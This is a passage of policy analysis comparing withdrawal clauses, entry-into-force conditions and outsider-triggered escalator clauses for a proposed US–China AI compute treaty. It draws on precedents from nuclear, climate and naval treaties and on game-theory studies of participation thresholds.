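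### Would a departing state comply?

The duty to dismantle applies during the notice period, while the treaty still binds the departing state. This makes legal sense because a treaty generally can't impose obligations on a state outside it. But a government that thinks its supreme interests are in danger, and that advanced AI could protect them, is among the least likely to hand over its chips. It could refuse, breaching the treaty before its withdrawal takes effect.

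The other members would then have to rely on Protective Actions, which would probably deter a state with few chips and no powerful allies. It is much harder to imagine the United States and China, both nuclear-armed superpowers, bombing each other's data centers. The draft's exit terms therefore look weakest for the two countries whose departure would do the most damage.

Supervising a withdrawal would also be awkward if the departing state sat on the Executive Council. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026). Read literally, Article XV makes no exception for a Council member that is leaving. If the United States left, it might have a say in approving where its own chips go, and China would be the only Council member checking the work. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*,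 which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids most of this problem with a council of 15 states that usually decides by majority. The later draft gives up that advantage for a smaller group that can act faster and better reflects who holds power.

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger barriers to exit that negotiators could add:

- American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's chips.
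- Manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip that needs continuing approval from several members. If a country left, the others would stop approving its licenses and its chips would stop working.
- Members could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

Any of these would make refusal much less useful, because the remaining members wouldn't need the leaver's cooperation. Killswitches address the superpower problem most directly, but they would also let one government disable hospitals' and businesses' permitted AI systems during an unrelated crisis. A hacker who gained control of the switch could do the same. Licensing covers only new chips, so a member with a large existing stock could leave and use those.

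The draft leaves out all three in favor of "minimal deterrence." It suggests that a little technological investment could supply any missing methods, which seems optimistic. Elsewhere, the same work says that the security of current AI chips probably wouldn't withstand a determined national government, but a killswitch or a license lock would have to.

MIRI's team treats the exit terms as provisional. In the annotations to the earlier version, they write that they are not policymakers, are not well versed in international law, and guessed at many of the numbers. They expect experts and negotiators to redraft the text. Scher and colleagues also concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Article XV is meant to leave them no lawful way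 to choose the second. The 2026 summary keeps the 12 months and the supervised dismantling, and calls the result "orderly withdrawal."

### Mutual destruction in place of a clause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a prominent 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on something like the killswitch. In this detailed scenario, which the group recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario has no treaty articles to compare with MIRI's.

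The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal. It argues that the plan gives plenty of detail on making computing visible to governments, and on a standoff in which either country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts losing its own, but lacks actual decision procedures. If so, the standoff would set the terms for leaving. A country could leave at any time, but it would have to guess whether the other side would sacrifice its own chips to stop it.

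Such a deterrent might hold for years, but the consequences of a breakdown would grow over that time. Forethought writes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while the stock of computing power keeps expanding, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. After two tenfold increases, a breakdown in 2033 would therefore set off an explosion 25 times faster than one at the start of the pause. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 600 times faster.

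*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a commentary on the scenario, rates breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects. That seems right for any agreement that lets members keep accumulating chips. MIRI's dismantling rule would help a lot if states obeyed it, because a state that left could not use its accumulated hardware to race.

### Four months' notice

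Finke instead starts from the concern that members should have enough time to stay ahead of an outsider. Finke bases the recommendation on an outsider that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data center contributes to a current frontier run.

Finke bases the notice period on the shorter of the two construction times mentioned earlier, about four months rather than 12. A member that gives notice on the day construction starts would then be free of the limit by the time even a very fast builder had finished.

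Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau make a departing state wait longer. The NPT requires slightly less notice, three months under Article X.1. Finke's appendix mistakenly gives the NPT period as six months, but this doesn't affect the recommendation, which is based on construction times.

Two of Finke's assumptions matter more. One is that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could monitor large-scale computing worldwide, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. The other is that construction times stay as they are. Finke notes that they could fall if the treaty's limit were low enough for a smaller, simpler facility to reach it. Under MIRI's limit, construction times would certainly fall, and four months would be too long for Finke's purpose.

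Under Finke's proposal, a member could withdraw or wait for the agreement to end after five years. MIRI's draft has no such end date. Before Finke's deadline, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering the dangers of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that grew unhappy in the fifth year might therefore wait, and avoid the bad reputation that comes with leaving early.

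Finke doesn't think highly of withdrawal clauses in general. Comparing ways to relax a limit, Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events low on accuracy, because a state may well leave when AI is no safer to develop than before, and low on verifiability, because others can't easily check that the claimed events justify leaving. Withdrawal rates high only on preserving sovereignty. Finke includes the clause largely because an outsider might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and would not recommend one if no such outsider existed. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, since Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably join.

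The argument for leaving out a clause is weaker than the argument for the four months. Finke supports leaving it out by citing the disputed withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But the naval treaty let any member end it on two years' notice after a long initial term, as Japan did, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no exit. Negotiators also can't be sure which countries will be able to reach the frontier in five years. If they left the clause out and guessed wrong, their governments would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules, which are slower and much less certain.

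The Miotti–Wasil treaty has the withdrawal terms closest to the NPT's. A departing state must tell the UN Secretary-General which extraordinary events it is citing. Its withdrawal takes effect six months later, and it keeps all its hardware. The treaty's initial compute ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's, so a state with a large stock of chips could exceed it within days of leaving.

### Who finishes first?

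To judge these notice periods, suppose the outsider starts building in month 0 and a member detects this and gives notice the same day. Finke gives no figure for training time, so assume that a run takes either side three months. If the outsider needs four months to build, it finishes training a model at the limit in month 7. If it needs 12 months, it finishes in month 15.

The table shows when the member would finish its first model above the limit. A member that had dismantled its clusters would need to rebuild them after its notice period ended. The last two columns assume that it could buy chips and nobody interfered.

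| Notice period | Member kept its chips | Member dismantled, then rebuilds in 4 months | Member dismantled, then rebuilds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (as in the NPT) | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 18 |
| 4 months (Finke) | Month 7 | Month 11 | Month 19 |
| 6 months (Miotti–Wasil) | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 21 |
| 12 months (MIRI) | Month 15 | Month 19 | Month 27 |

Finke's four-month period works as Finke intended. A member that kept its chips finishes its model in the same month as the faster outsider and eight months before the slower one. Its model is also better, because it was trained past the limit, while the outsider's only reached it. The member already had models trained at the limit before then, so it never falls behind.

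If withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, a member that kept its chips finishes at the same time as the slow outsider and eight months after the fast one. If the fast outsider instead trained a single model from month 4 to month 15, it could use almost four times the compute limit. The member might still be able to catch up, because if it had four times as many chips, it could use slightly more compute than that in its own three-month run. How much harm the delay does depends on what the outsider could do with its lead.

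A member that dismantled its chips can't win a race against an outsider that builds equally fast, because both have to build and then train, and the member starts later by the length of its notice period. It could still beat a slow outsider if it rebuilt in four months and its notice period was no more than six months. With MIRI's 12-month notice period, it loses in every case. The table also overstates the member's chances, because the remaining members would refuse to sell it chips and could attack the construction site. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned both their chips and the supply chain that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A departing state that had to make its own chips would need closer to that long than to four months.

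Any delay before the member gives notice pushes back every date in the table. The Baltic states gave formal notice of leaving the landmine convention about three months after their ministers recommended it. A member that took as long under Finke's terms would finish in month 10, three months after the fast outsider. It might make up some of that time if it spotted the outsider buying chips before construction began.

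A member might also try to shorten its wait as North Korea did, by counting days from an earlier, suspended withdrawal notice. Neither Article XV nor the Miotti–Wasil clause addresses this tactic. It would be less attractive under MIRI's terms, because the member would have to start giving up its chips as soon as it gave notice.

The remaining members have the opposite interest in timing. An American departure would alarm China far more than a third state's first big data center, and four months would give it little time to prepare. China's safest response would be to give its own notice the same week. Both countries would then leave the treaty within days of each other, and the limit would have failed because of a third state that had not yet trained any models.

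Even a well-chosen notice period may not suit a treaty for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original gap because most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as it gets closer. If both stop for two years while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, and the follower then restarts, it catches up in 5.74 months.

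Gan takes the main inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario and doesn't present them as estimates for any real country. The follower in the model is a member that cheats, but an outsider that had been accumulating chips without using them for frontier training would pose the same problem. At the start, the leader would still have six months before the follower drew level if it had to give six months' notice. Two years later, the follower would draw level before the six months' notice ended, and even Finke's four months' notice would leave the leader less than two months. Even if members agreed on a suitable notice period when they signed, they would need to amend the treaty to keep it suitable.

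## Which states must join before the limits bind anyone?

Exit clauses help a member that has already accepted a limit, while an entry-into-force condition protects a government earlier by delaying the limit until the states it names have joined. If the condition named the United States and China, the US Senate could approve a compute limit, but it wouldn't apply to American labs until China had approved it too, so neither country would be restricted alone.

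Negotiators can require ratification by a minimum number of states, by states that account for a set share of the activity they want to limit, by specific named states, or by some combination of these.

| Treaty | What had to happen first | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 65 ratifications | Nobody |
| NPT, 1968 | Ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Each of the three |
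| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Nobody at first |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Each of the 44 |

Requiring only a set number of ratifications protects a joiner least, because the treaty can take effect without the joiner's rival. But it does put pressure on powerful holdouts. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown to the convention taking effect. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the governing council and its chemical companies would face trade restrictions. It ratified four days before the deadline. If the convention had specifically required American ratification, the Senate could have taken as long as it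 liked.

### The test ban and its 44 names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left legal. Thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it, it is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and still lacks nine of them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have neither signed nor ratified, and Russia has revoked its ratification.

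The negotiators of the nuclear test ban considered letting it take effect after a set number of ratifications. Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explains that key governments rejected this because they wanted all eight states capable of testing to join: the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. The negotiators settled on a technical formula that required ratification by 44 states, the members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. The NPT already forbids 35 of them to have nuclear weapons, so their ratifications add little, but each can stop the treaty from taking effect, as Egypt and Iran still do by not ratifying.

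Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt argued hardest for the list, according to *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson, 2018). Three of those four are now keeping the treaty from entering into force. Some of them may have wanted a demanding condition because they expected it not to be met, since a government that dislikes a treaty can badly damage it by insisting that everyone join. India objected to being on a list it hadn't agreed to and voted against the treaty.

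The United States had proposed that, once all five recognized nuclear powers had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference to decide whether to waive the requirement that the remaining listed states ratify. Britain opposed the idea, and the final text left it out. Carlson treats the lack of a waiver as a large part of the problem, but this one would not have helped, because it could not be used until the United States and China ratified, and neither has.

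The holdouts are partly waiting for each other. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would ratify as soon as American ratification was certain. They had considered ratifying first, but concluded that Washington would give nothing in return and China would lose its leverage, as they thought Russia had by ratifying in 2000. Indian contacts saw no point in reopening the question until both the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had made its accession depend on India's. Canada feared this kind of mutual waiting when Nigeria proposed its clause on absent neighbors in the NPT talks.

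Russia's reversal on the nuclear test ban treaty shows that a state can also easily take back its ratification of a treaty that is not in force. Both houses of parliament voted unanimously to revoke the ratification in October 2023, and President Putin signed the law on November 2. *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that he had described the step as a tit-for-tat response to the United States, which had never ratified. A Russian envoy said the law put the two countries "on an equal footing," according to *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (TASS, 2023). If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to invoke its supreme-interests clause and wait six months, but it needed only a domestic law. Russia remains a signatory, still hosts monitoring stations and said it would test only if the United States tested first.

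The treaty has still had some effect. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in 1996 to build the monitoring network before the ban took effect. By 2019 the network was about 90% complete and had detected all six North Korean tests. The world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 in the five decades before. But national moratoriums are mostly responsible for this decline, and they look weaker now that the United States and Russia have both threatened, in late 2025, to resume testing. The treaty's on-site inspections can't start until it enters into force. An AI agreement would suffer more from such a delay, because a training run doesn't produce a seismic signal that can be detected from other continents, as a nuclear explosion does.

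### How Kyoto gave Russia a price

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialized countries, and its 55% condition was meant to ensure that enough of the biggest polluters took part. The United States produced about 36% of these countries' 1990 emissions, but it could not block the protocol alone because the others produced about 64%. A state with a share *s* of the total can block a treaty alone only if the threshold is above 100% − *s*. A threshold of about 65% would have made American membership necessary.

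When President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, Russia gained an effective veto because it had about 17% of the emissions that counted toward entry into force. By 2004 the states that had ratified accounted for only 44%, and no realistic combination of the remaining countries could replace Russia. Russia used this position to win concessions. At the 2001 talks it had nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, from 17 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its move toward ratification. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

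Russia gave up very little in return. Its economy had collapsed after 1990, so its emissions were already far below its target. The condition gave the most bargaining power to the country whose participation changed the least, because it could not be met without Russia once another country had refused to join.

Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002, but in December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that it would withdraw. He said that Kyoto could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. China had ratified, but as a developing country it had no target. Kent also said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, since Canada was far above its own target and would have had to buy credits. His complaint about outsiders was accurate, but he made it when staying would have been expensive, and Canada had known when it ratified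 that neither country would be bound by a target. The entry condition did not prevent this because it counted only industrialized countries, and its threshold was low enough to meet without the largest of them, the United States.

### Tlatelolco's individual waivers

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its conditions for entry into force were even stricter than the test ban's. Every state in the region and every outside power with territory there had to ratify. All the nuclear powers had to promise to respect the zone, and members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

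A ratifying state could declare that it waived some or all of the treaty's conditions for taking effect, and the treaty then bound that state at once. Eleven states had done so by April 1969, enough to set up the treaty's regional agency. Others followed over the years, while more cautious governments kept all the conditions. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, both without the waiver, so the treaty did not bind them. Argentina signed but did not ratify.

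That left the region's two serious nuclear programs, in Brazil and Argentina, outside the ban for about 25 years. The smaller members accepted this, presumably because none of them had been about to build a bomb and so gave up little by promising not to. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and in 1994 both brought the treaty into force for themselves. Cuba, the last state in the region, ratified in 2002. The waiver let the treaty start early and grow, but the states that used it were mostly those for which waiting would have protected nothing. (The treaty also has a rule for suspending it if a new nuclear power appears, which belongs with the later treaties that tied limits to outsiders.)

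### Why a threshold can turn a free-rider into a joiner

Economists studying climate treaties have explained why a participation threshold can do more than reassure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that restrains itself loses 7, and its restraint makes every country, itself included, safer by an amount worth 2. With *k* countries restrained, each of them gets 2*k* − 7, and each outsider gets 2*k*.

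| Countries restrained | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 13 | none left |

If the treaty binds each country as soon as it ratifies, a country that joins always gives up 7 and gains 2. So nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each of the ten would get 13 if they all restrained themselves.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only when four countries have ratified it, and three already have. The next country gets 1 if it joins and 0 if it stays out, because then there is no treaty. It can no longer free-ride, since the others won't hold back without it. This makes it a pivotal joiner. Once four are in, though, a fifth country can free-ride again. It gets 8 outside and only 3 inside, so the treaty stops growing at its threshold.

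Requiring all ten countries to ratify may fail, even though each would then choose between 13 and 0 and could never be worse off for ratifying. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the standard work on the subject, explains that countries must believe there will be no treaty unless all ten join. If nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine can drop the rule, go ahead without the tenth and get 11 each. The tenth expects this, so it stays out to get 18. With a threshold of four, the threat to have no treaty is believable, because three countries that went ahead alone would each lose 1. The treaties that sustain themselves in Barrett's models are therefore often small.

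Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why countries would agree to such a threshold. In their model, countries first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. They choose a binding threshold below full membership. Even countries that intend to stay out accept it, because they prefer a treaty they can free-ride on to no treaty. This result assumes that countries will keep to the threshold they chose, which Barrett doubts. The test ban is some evidence for the assumption, because its ratifying states have had thirty years to agree among themselves to go ahead and haven't done so.

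Experiments suggest that the reassurance a threshold provides raises participation only modestly. Dawes, Orbell, Simmons and van de Kragt (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, put strangers in groups of seven and gave each person five dollars. If enough of them gave up their money (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received ten dollars, including those who had kept theirs. In the basic game, contributors lost their five dollars if the group fell short, and about half of people contributed. In a second version, they got their money back if too few others gave, much as an entry-into-force condition protects a state, and contributions rose only to around 60%. A third version offered no refund, but everyone in a successful group ended up with the same ten dollars, so holding out earned nothing extra, and nearly nine in ten contributed.

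Removing the reward for letting others sacrifice helped a lot, while removing the fear of sacrificing alone helped only a little. Requiring every state to join before the limits take effect does both, because no state is bound alone and none can benefit from the treaty while staying out.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) found that people often insist that everyone join. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, groups of four decided whether to join an organization that would force its members to contribute to a common fund. The organization started only if everyone who had joined then agreed to it. Each point contributed returned either 0.4 or 0.65 points to every player. Two members were enough to come out ahead at the higher rate, since 2 × 0.65 is more than 1, and three were enough at the lower rate. Players were still often unwilling to start an organization that left someone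 outside to benefit for free, and gave up gains to avoid being exploited.

The participants were students playing for small sums, and the outsider in the experiment could only benefit from the fund. A government deciding whether to hold back its AI companies would have to consider that an outsider might use its lead against the country, so it would probably be at least as unwilling as the students were to start without its main rival.

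### Whom would an AI agreement have to name?

The United States and China must both join. Scher and colleagues don't think an agreement is viable without both, and estimate that an American halt alone would gain only about six months. This is close to the situation in which a threshold works best. Neither government would stop without the other, so each can believe that its own refusal would prevent an agreement.

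The threshold still can't make a state want the treaty. A pivotal state joins if it prefers mutual restraint to an open race, and a government that expects to win the race may prefer to run it. India refused the test ban because it wanted to be able to test nuclear weapons, as it did in 1998, and was not bluffing to free-ride on other countries' restraint. If Trump's comments in September reflect settled American policy, naming the United States as a required member would only delay the treaty until another president takes office.

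Beyond those two, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands because of their place in the chip supply chain, and South Korea would belong on the same list for its memory chips. The agreement needs these states to keep chips and equipment away from outsiders, although none of them is likely to train the model that the members fear. A binding export arrangement with them would work nearly as well as full membership. American companies supply parts and software throughout the industry, which already gives Washington considerable influence over what these states sell.

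Taiwan would be difficult to name as a required member because China does not accept that it is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. It isn't a member, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty could require a similar inspection agreement for Taiwan's chip plants before the treaty's limits take effect. The Treaty of Tlatelolco is a partial precedent because its conditions for taking effect included inspection agreements as well as ratifications.

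The hardest states to decide on are those with large stocks of chips but no leading AI company. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would undermine a deal between the United States and China that lacked global enforcement, probably within a couple of years, so such a state could do real harm by staying out. But it would know that the two leaders would gain a good deal from going ahead without it, at least for a while. Requiring it to join before the limits take effect would therefore put little pressure on it, and would let it demand concessions for joining, as Russia did under the Kyoto Protocol.

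Instead of naming the states that must join, negotiators could require ratification by states with a given share of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China, though the sample covered only a fraction of the world's total. With those shares, an agreement with a 55% threshold, like Kyoto's, could take effect with the United States as its only large member. A threshold that required both the United States and China, but no one else, would have to be above 85% and no higher than 90%. If other countries' combined share then grew from 10% to 16%, an 86% threshold would require some of them to join too. Kyoto's threshold used published data for a fixed year, but chip stocks change within months, governments have reasons to hide them, and a company from one country may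 own a data center in another. Naming the United States and China would be simpler and would not go out of date as quickly.

### What the MIRI draft leaves open

Several deadlines in the MIRI draft run from the day the treaty enters into force. Members must consolidate their large chip clusters within 120 days, for instance. But none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarizes them, sets a condition for entry into force. Without one, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and the treaty would enter into force once all the states that negotiated it had agreed to be bound.

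MIRI frames the deal as one that the United States and China negotiate and then open to others. In that case the default works well, because both must ratify and no other state can delay them. If twenty governments took part in the drafting, each would have a veto, probably without anyone intending it. The draft already depends on the United States and China in other ways. They run the Executive Council and supply the inspectors who must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP. A sentence naming them as the two states that must ratify would make the starting condition as clear as the rest of the draft.

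MIRI does not think every other state has to join at the start. It writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. It expects the founders to bear most of the monitoring costs early on, when a few members must watch many outsiders, and then to draw in smaller countries once joining is cheaper. It eventually wants membership at least as wide as the NPT's.

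The same work lists ways a partial coalition could break down. Researchers might move to countries outside it, and members might leave the agreement and join a race if they weren't sure they could stop an outsider's project. Even so, a coalition can work with many states absent if it includes the United States and China and has influence over most of the supply chain. Without either country, it can work with hardly any other states absent.

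### Between a veto and exposure

Requiring a state to join before the limits take effect protects the other members from being bound while it remains free, but also lets it block the agreement. The United States and China should both be required. Neither would accept a cap that left the other free, so a formal veto would give each only the power it already has. Any other state should be required only if the members would not go ahead without it.

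Waiting also does more harm here than it did for the test ban, because chips and algorithms keep improving. The MIRI draft would even give governments a reason to speed up AI development before the treaty takes effect. Under the draft, any model created before entry into force counts as an existing model, so its owner may keep using it and train it further by up to 10^23 FLOP. A developer that expected the treaty to start in a year would want to finish the largest model it could before then.

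A waiver could shorten the wait if the drafters included it from the start. The CTBT's members can't easily add one now. A treaty's amendment procedure doesn't operate until the treaty is in force, and Carlson thinks any agreement to disregard the list would need a consensus of the ratifying states, which looks unattainable. An AI treaty could make the two leaders' ratification a fixed requirement and let them jointly waive the requirement that other countries ratify. It could also let other countries accept the limit early, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco did. Countries with no prospect of reaching the limit would lose little by accepting it early, and their chips would then come under inspection.

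Provisional application is the other way to start sooner. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The 1947 trade agreement, GATT, operated this way for 47 years, and the United States and Russia applied parts of the New START nuclear treaty provisionally. The United States and China could begin chip inventories and inspections when they signed, as the CTBT's signatories did with seismic stations, and delay the cap until both had ratified. They would then have some evidence of each other's computing power before the cap restricted either of them.

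Applying the cap provisionally would be riskier. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a state can end provisional application by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join, without giving advance notice or citing extraordinary events. That would suit a government afraid of being trapped, but a rival could train up to the moment it left. Ratifying on the same day would be a cleaner way to keep states from waiting for each other to go first. France and Britain did this with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1998, and the United States and China submitted their acceptances of the Paris climate agreement together in 2016.

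However well drafted, a condition on which states must join protects members only when the treaty takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start. If the United States and China ratified together and the United States left two years later, China would still be bound by the limit until it gave notice and its own notice period ended. Members that want their obligations to keep depending on what others do have to write that into the limit itself.

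## What happened when earlier treaties tied their limits to outsiders' behaviour?

In the 1930s, the leading naval powers signed two treaties that each let members exceed a limit when countries outside the treaty built ships that worried them. Contemporaries called these rules escalator clauses. Members used the first in 1936 and the second in 1938, and their diplomats' telegrams show how they argued over it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin America's nuclear-weapons ban, has a similar rule that nobody seems to have used.

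### Article 21 and the old destroyers

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan could own. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not these limits, because they couldn't settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean. According to the New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three members added Article 21 mainly because this rivalry threatened Britain.

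The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) lets any of the three members bound by its limits add tonnage if, in that member's own opinion, new construction by a power outside the limits has materially affected its national security. The member must first tell the other two how much tonnage it will add, in which categories and why. The other two may then make proportionate increases in the same categories. All three must consult promptly, but nobody can veto an increase or demand evidence, and there is no waiting period.

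The drafters didn't define "proportionate." American officials disagreed in 1930 over whether another member's increase in light cruisers would entitle the United States to more heavy cruisers, and they never settled the question.

The tonnage ceilings applied only on December 31, 1936, the day the treaty expired, and members had to scrap any excess by then. Lord Stanley, speaking for the British navy, told the House of Commons in May 1936 that the ceiling of 150,000 tons would leave Britain and the dominions with 117 completed destroyers, 43 of them more than twelve years old. The government wanted to keep another 37 old destroyers, about 40,000 tons, according to Hansard (1936), the official record of parliamentary debates. It wanted them because European countries outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and destroyers were the main defense against submarines.

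Britain first tried to get the other two members to agree. Winston Churchill, then out of government, pointed out in the same debate that the clause required only notice. The Americans also wanted Britain to use the clause. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote on June 4, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, that a formal notice would be preferable, and he reserved the right to keep a proportionate amount of destroyer tonnage in response. An informal understanding might not have given the United States such a clear right.

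Britain gave notice on July 15, and in August the United States announced that it would match the increase. Japan's destroyer quota was 105,500 tons, so its share was smaller:

105,500 × (40,000 ÷ 150,000) ≈ 28,100 tons

Japan had only 11,059 tons of surplus old destroyers. It proposed to make up most of the difference by keeping 15,598 tons of old submarines, according to a September 2 dispatch in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

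The treaty didn't allow this, because the others could increase only the category Britain had specified, which was destroyers. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, Robert Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported that British officials didn't find the old submarines very alarming, though they couldn't follow how Japan had reached its figures. Britain had no surplus submarines to keep in reply, according to Papers Past's *Japanese Navy*. Washington objected more strongly, and the navy secretary, Claude Swanson, said the plan would violate the treaty, according to the Southland Times' *Japan's Naval Plans* (1936). The State Department told Japan that it could keep the submarines only if it gave its own notice, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, a dated summary of the American correspondence.

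Japan eventually agreed to use Article 21. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* describes a Japanese diplomat's visit to the State Department on December 17. He said Japan wanted the submarines for national defense "in the present international situation," but he named no outsider and no ships. The Americans replied that Japan could be the "sole judge" of its own security as long as it used Article 21, and that they appreciated its doing so. They had insisted on the procedure but let the condition about outsiders become a formality.

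By the end of the year the three members had sent each other a series of notices:

| Date in 1936 | Member | What it claimed the right to keep | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Britain | 40,000 tons of destroyers | Its own security |
| August 14 | United States | 40,000 tons of destroyers | Matching Britain |
| August 31 | Japan | 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines | Matching Britain |
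| December 24 | Britain | Five old light cruisers | Its own security |
| December 28 | Japan | The same 15,598 tons of submarines | Its own security |
| December 29 | Japan | One old cruiser of 3,120 tons | Matching Britain |
| December 29 | United States | A proportionate amount of cruisers | Matching Britain |
| December 30 | United States | A proportionate amount of submarines | Matching Japan |

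A New Zealand Herald editorial had already warned in September that a problem that began in the Mediterranean had reached the Pacific, where it could speed up a naval race. The paper suspected that the United States and Japan were reacting more to each other than to British destroyers. An AI agreement between the United States and China could run into the same problem, since each worries more about the other than about any outsider.

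The chain reaction was mild, because members were only keeping existing ships they would otherwise have scrapped. They also didn't always keep as much as they were allowed. The five British cruisers came to about 21,000 tons, which would have entitled Japan to about 11,000. Japan kept a single ship, as its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. The United States had no old cruisers to keep, so its right to match Britain's was of no use. The last notice came one day before the treaty expired. After that the three countries had no limits on total tonnage, so nobody can know whether they would have kept responding to each other.

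The proportion rule limited the first round of increases. Even with the submarines, Japan's total of 26,657 tons was within its share. But the rule couldn't restrain a member that wanted something its share didn't cover, because that member could send its own notice. Article 17 also added to the increase by letting members transfer tonnage from light cruisers to destroyers, up to 10% of the destroyer allowance. The United States used it to keep another 19,000 tons, which is 10% of the raised allowance of 190,000 tons rather than the original 150,000. It would therefore finish with 209,000 tons of destroyers to Britain's 190,000, according to Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936).

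### A gun limit with a deadline

Japan wanted a treaty that gave every major navy the same maximum tonnage, and it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 when the others refused. President Roosevelt still hoped to keep the existing tonnage limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them. But the United States, Britain and France dropped the limits on total tonnage in the treaty they signed on March 25, which restricted only the size and armament of each ship, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship. Italy took part in the talks but didn't sign.

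Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as printed by NavWeaps, limited battleships to 14-inch guns. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Treaty of 1922 had not accepted the lower figure by April 1, 1937, at the latest. Japan and Italy were the only parties to the Washington Treaty that were not among the later treaty's three signatories.

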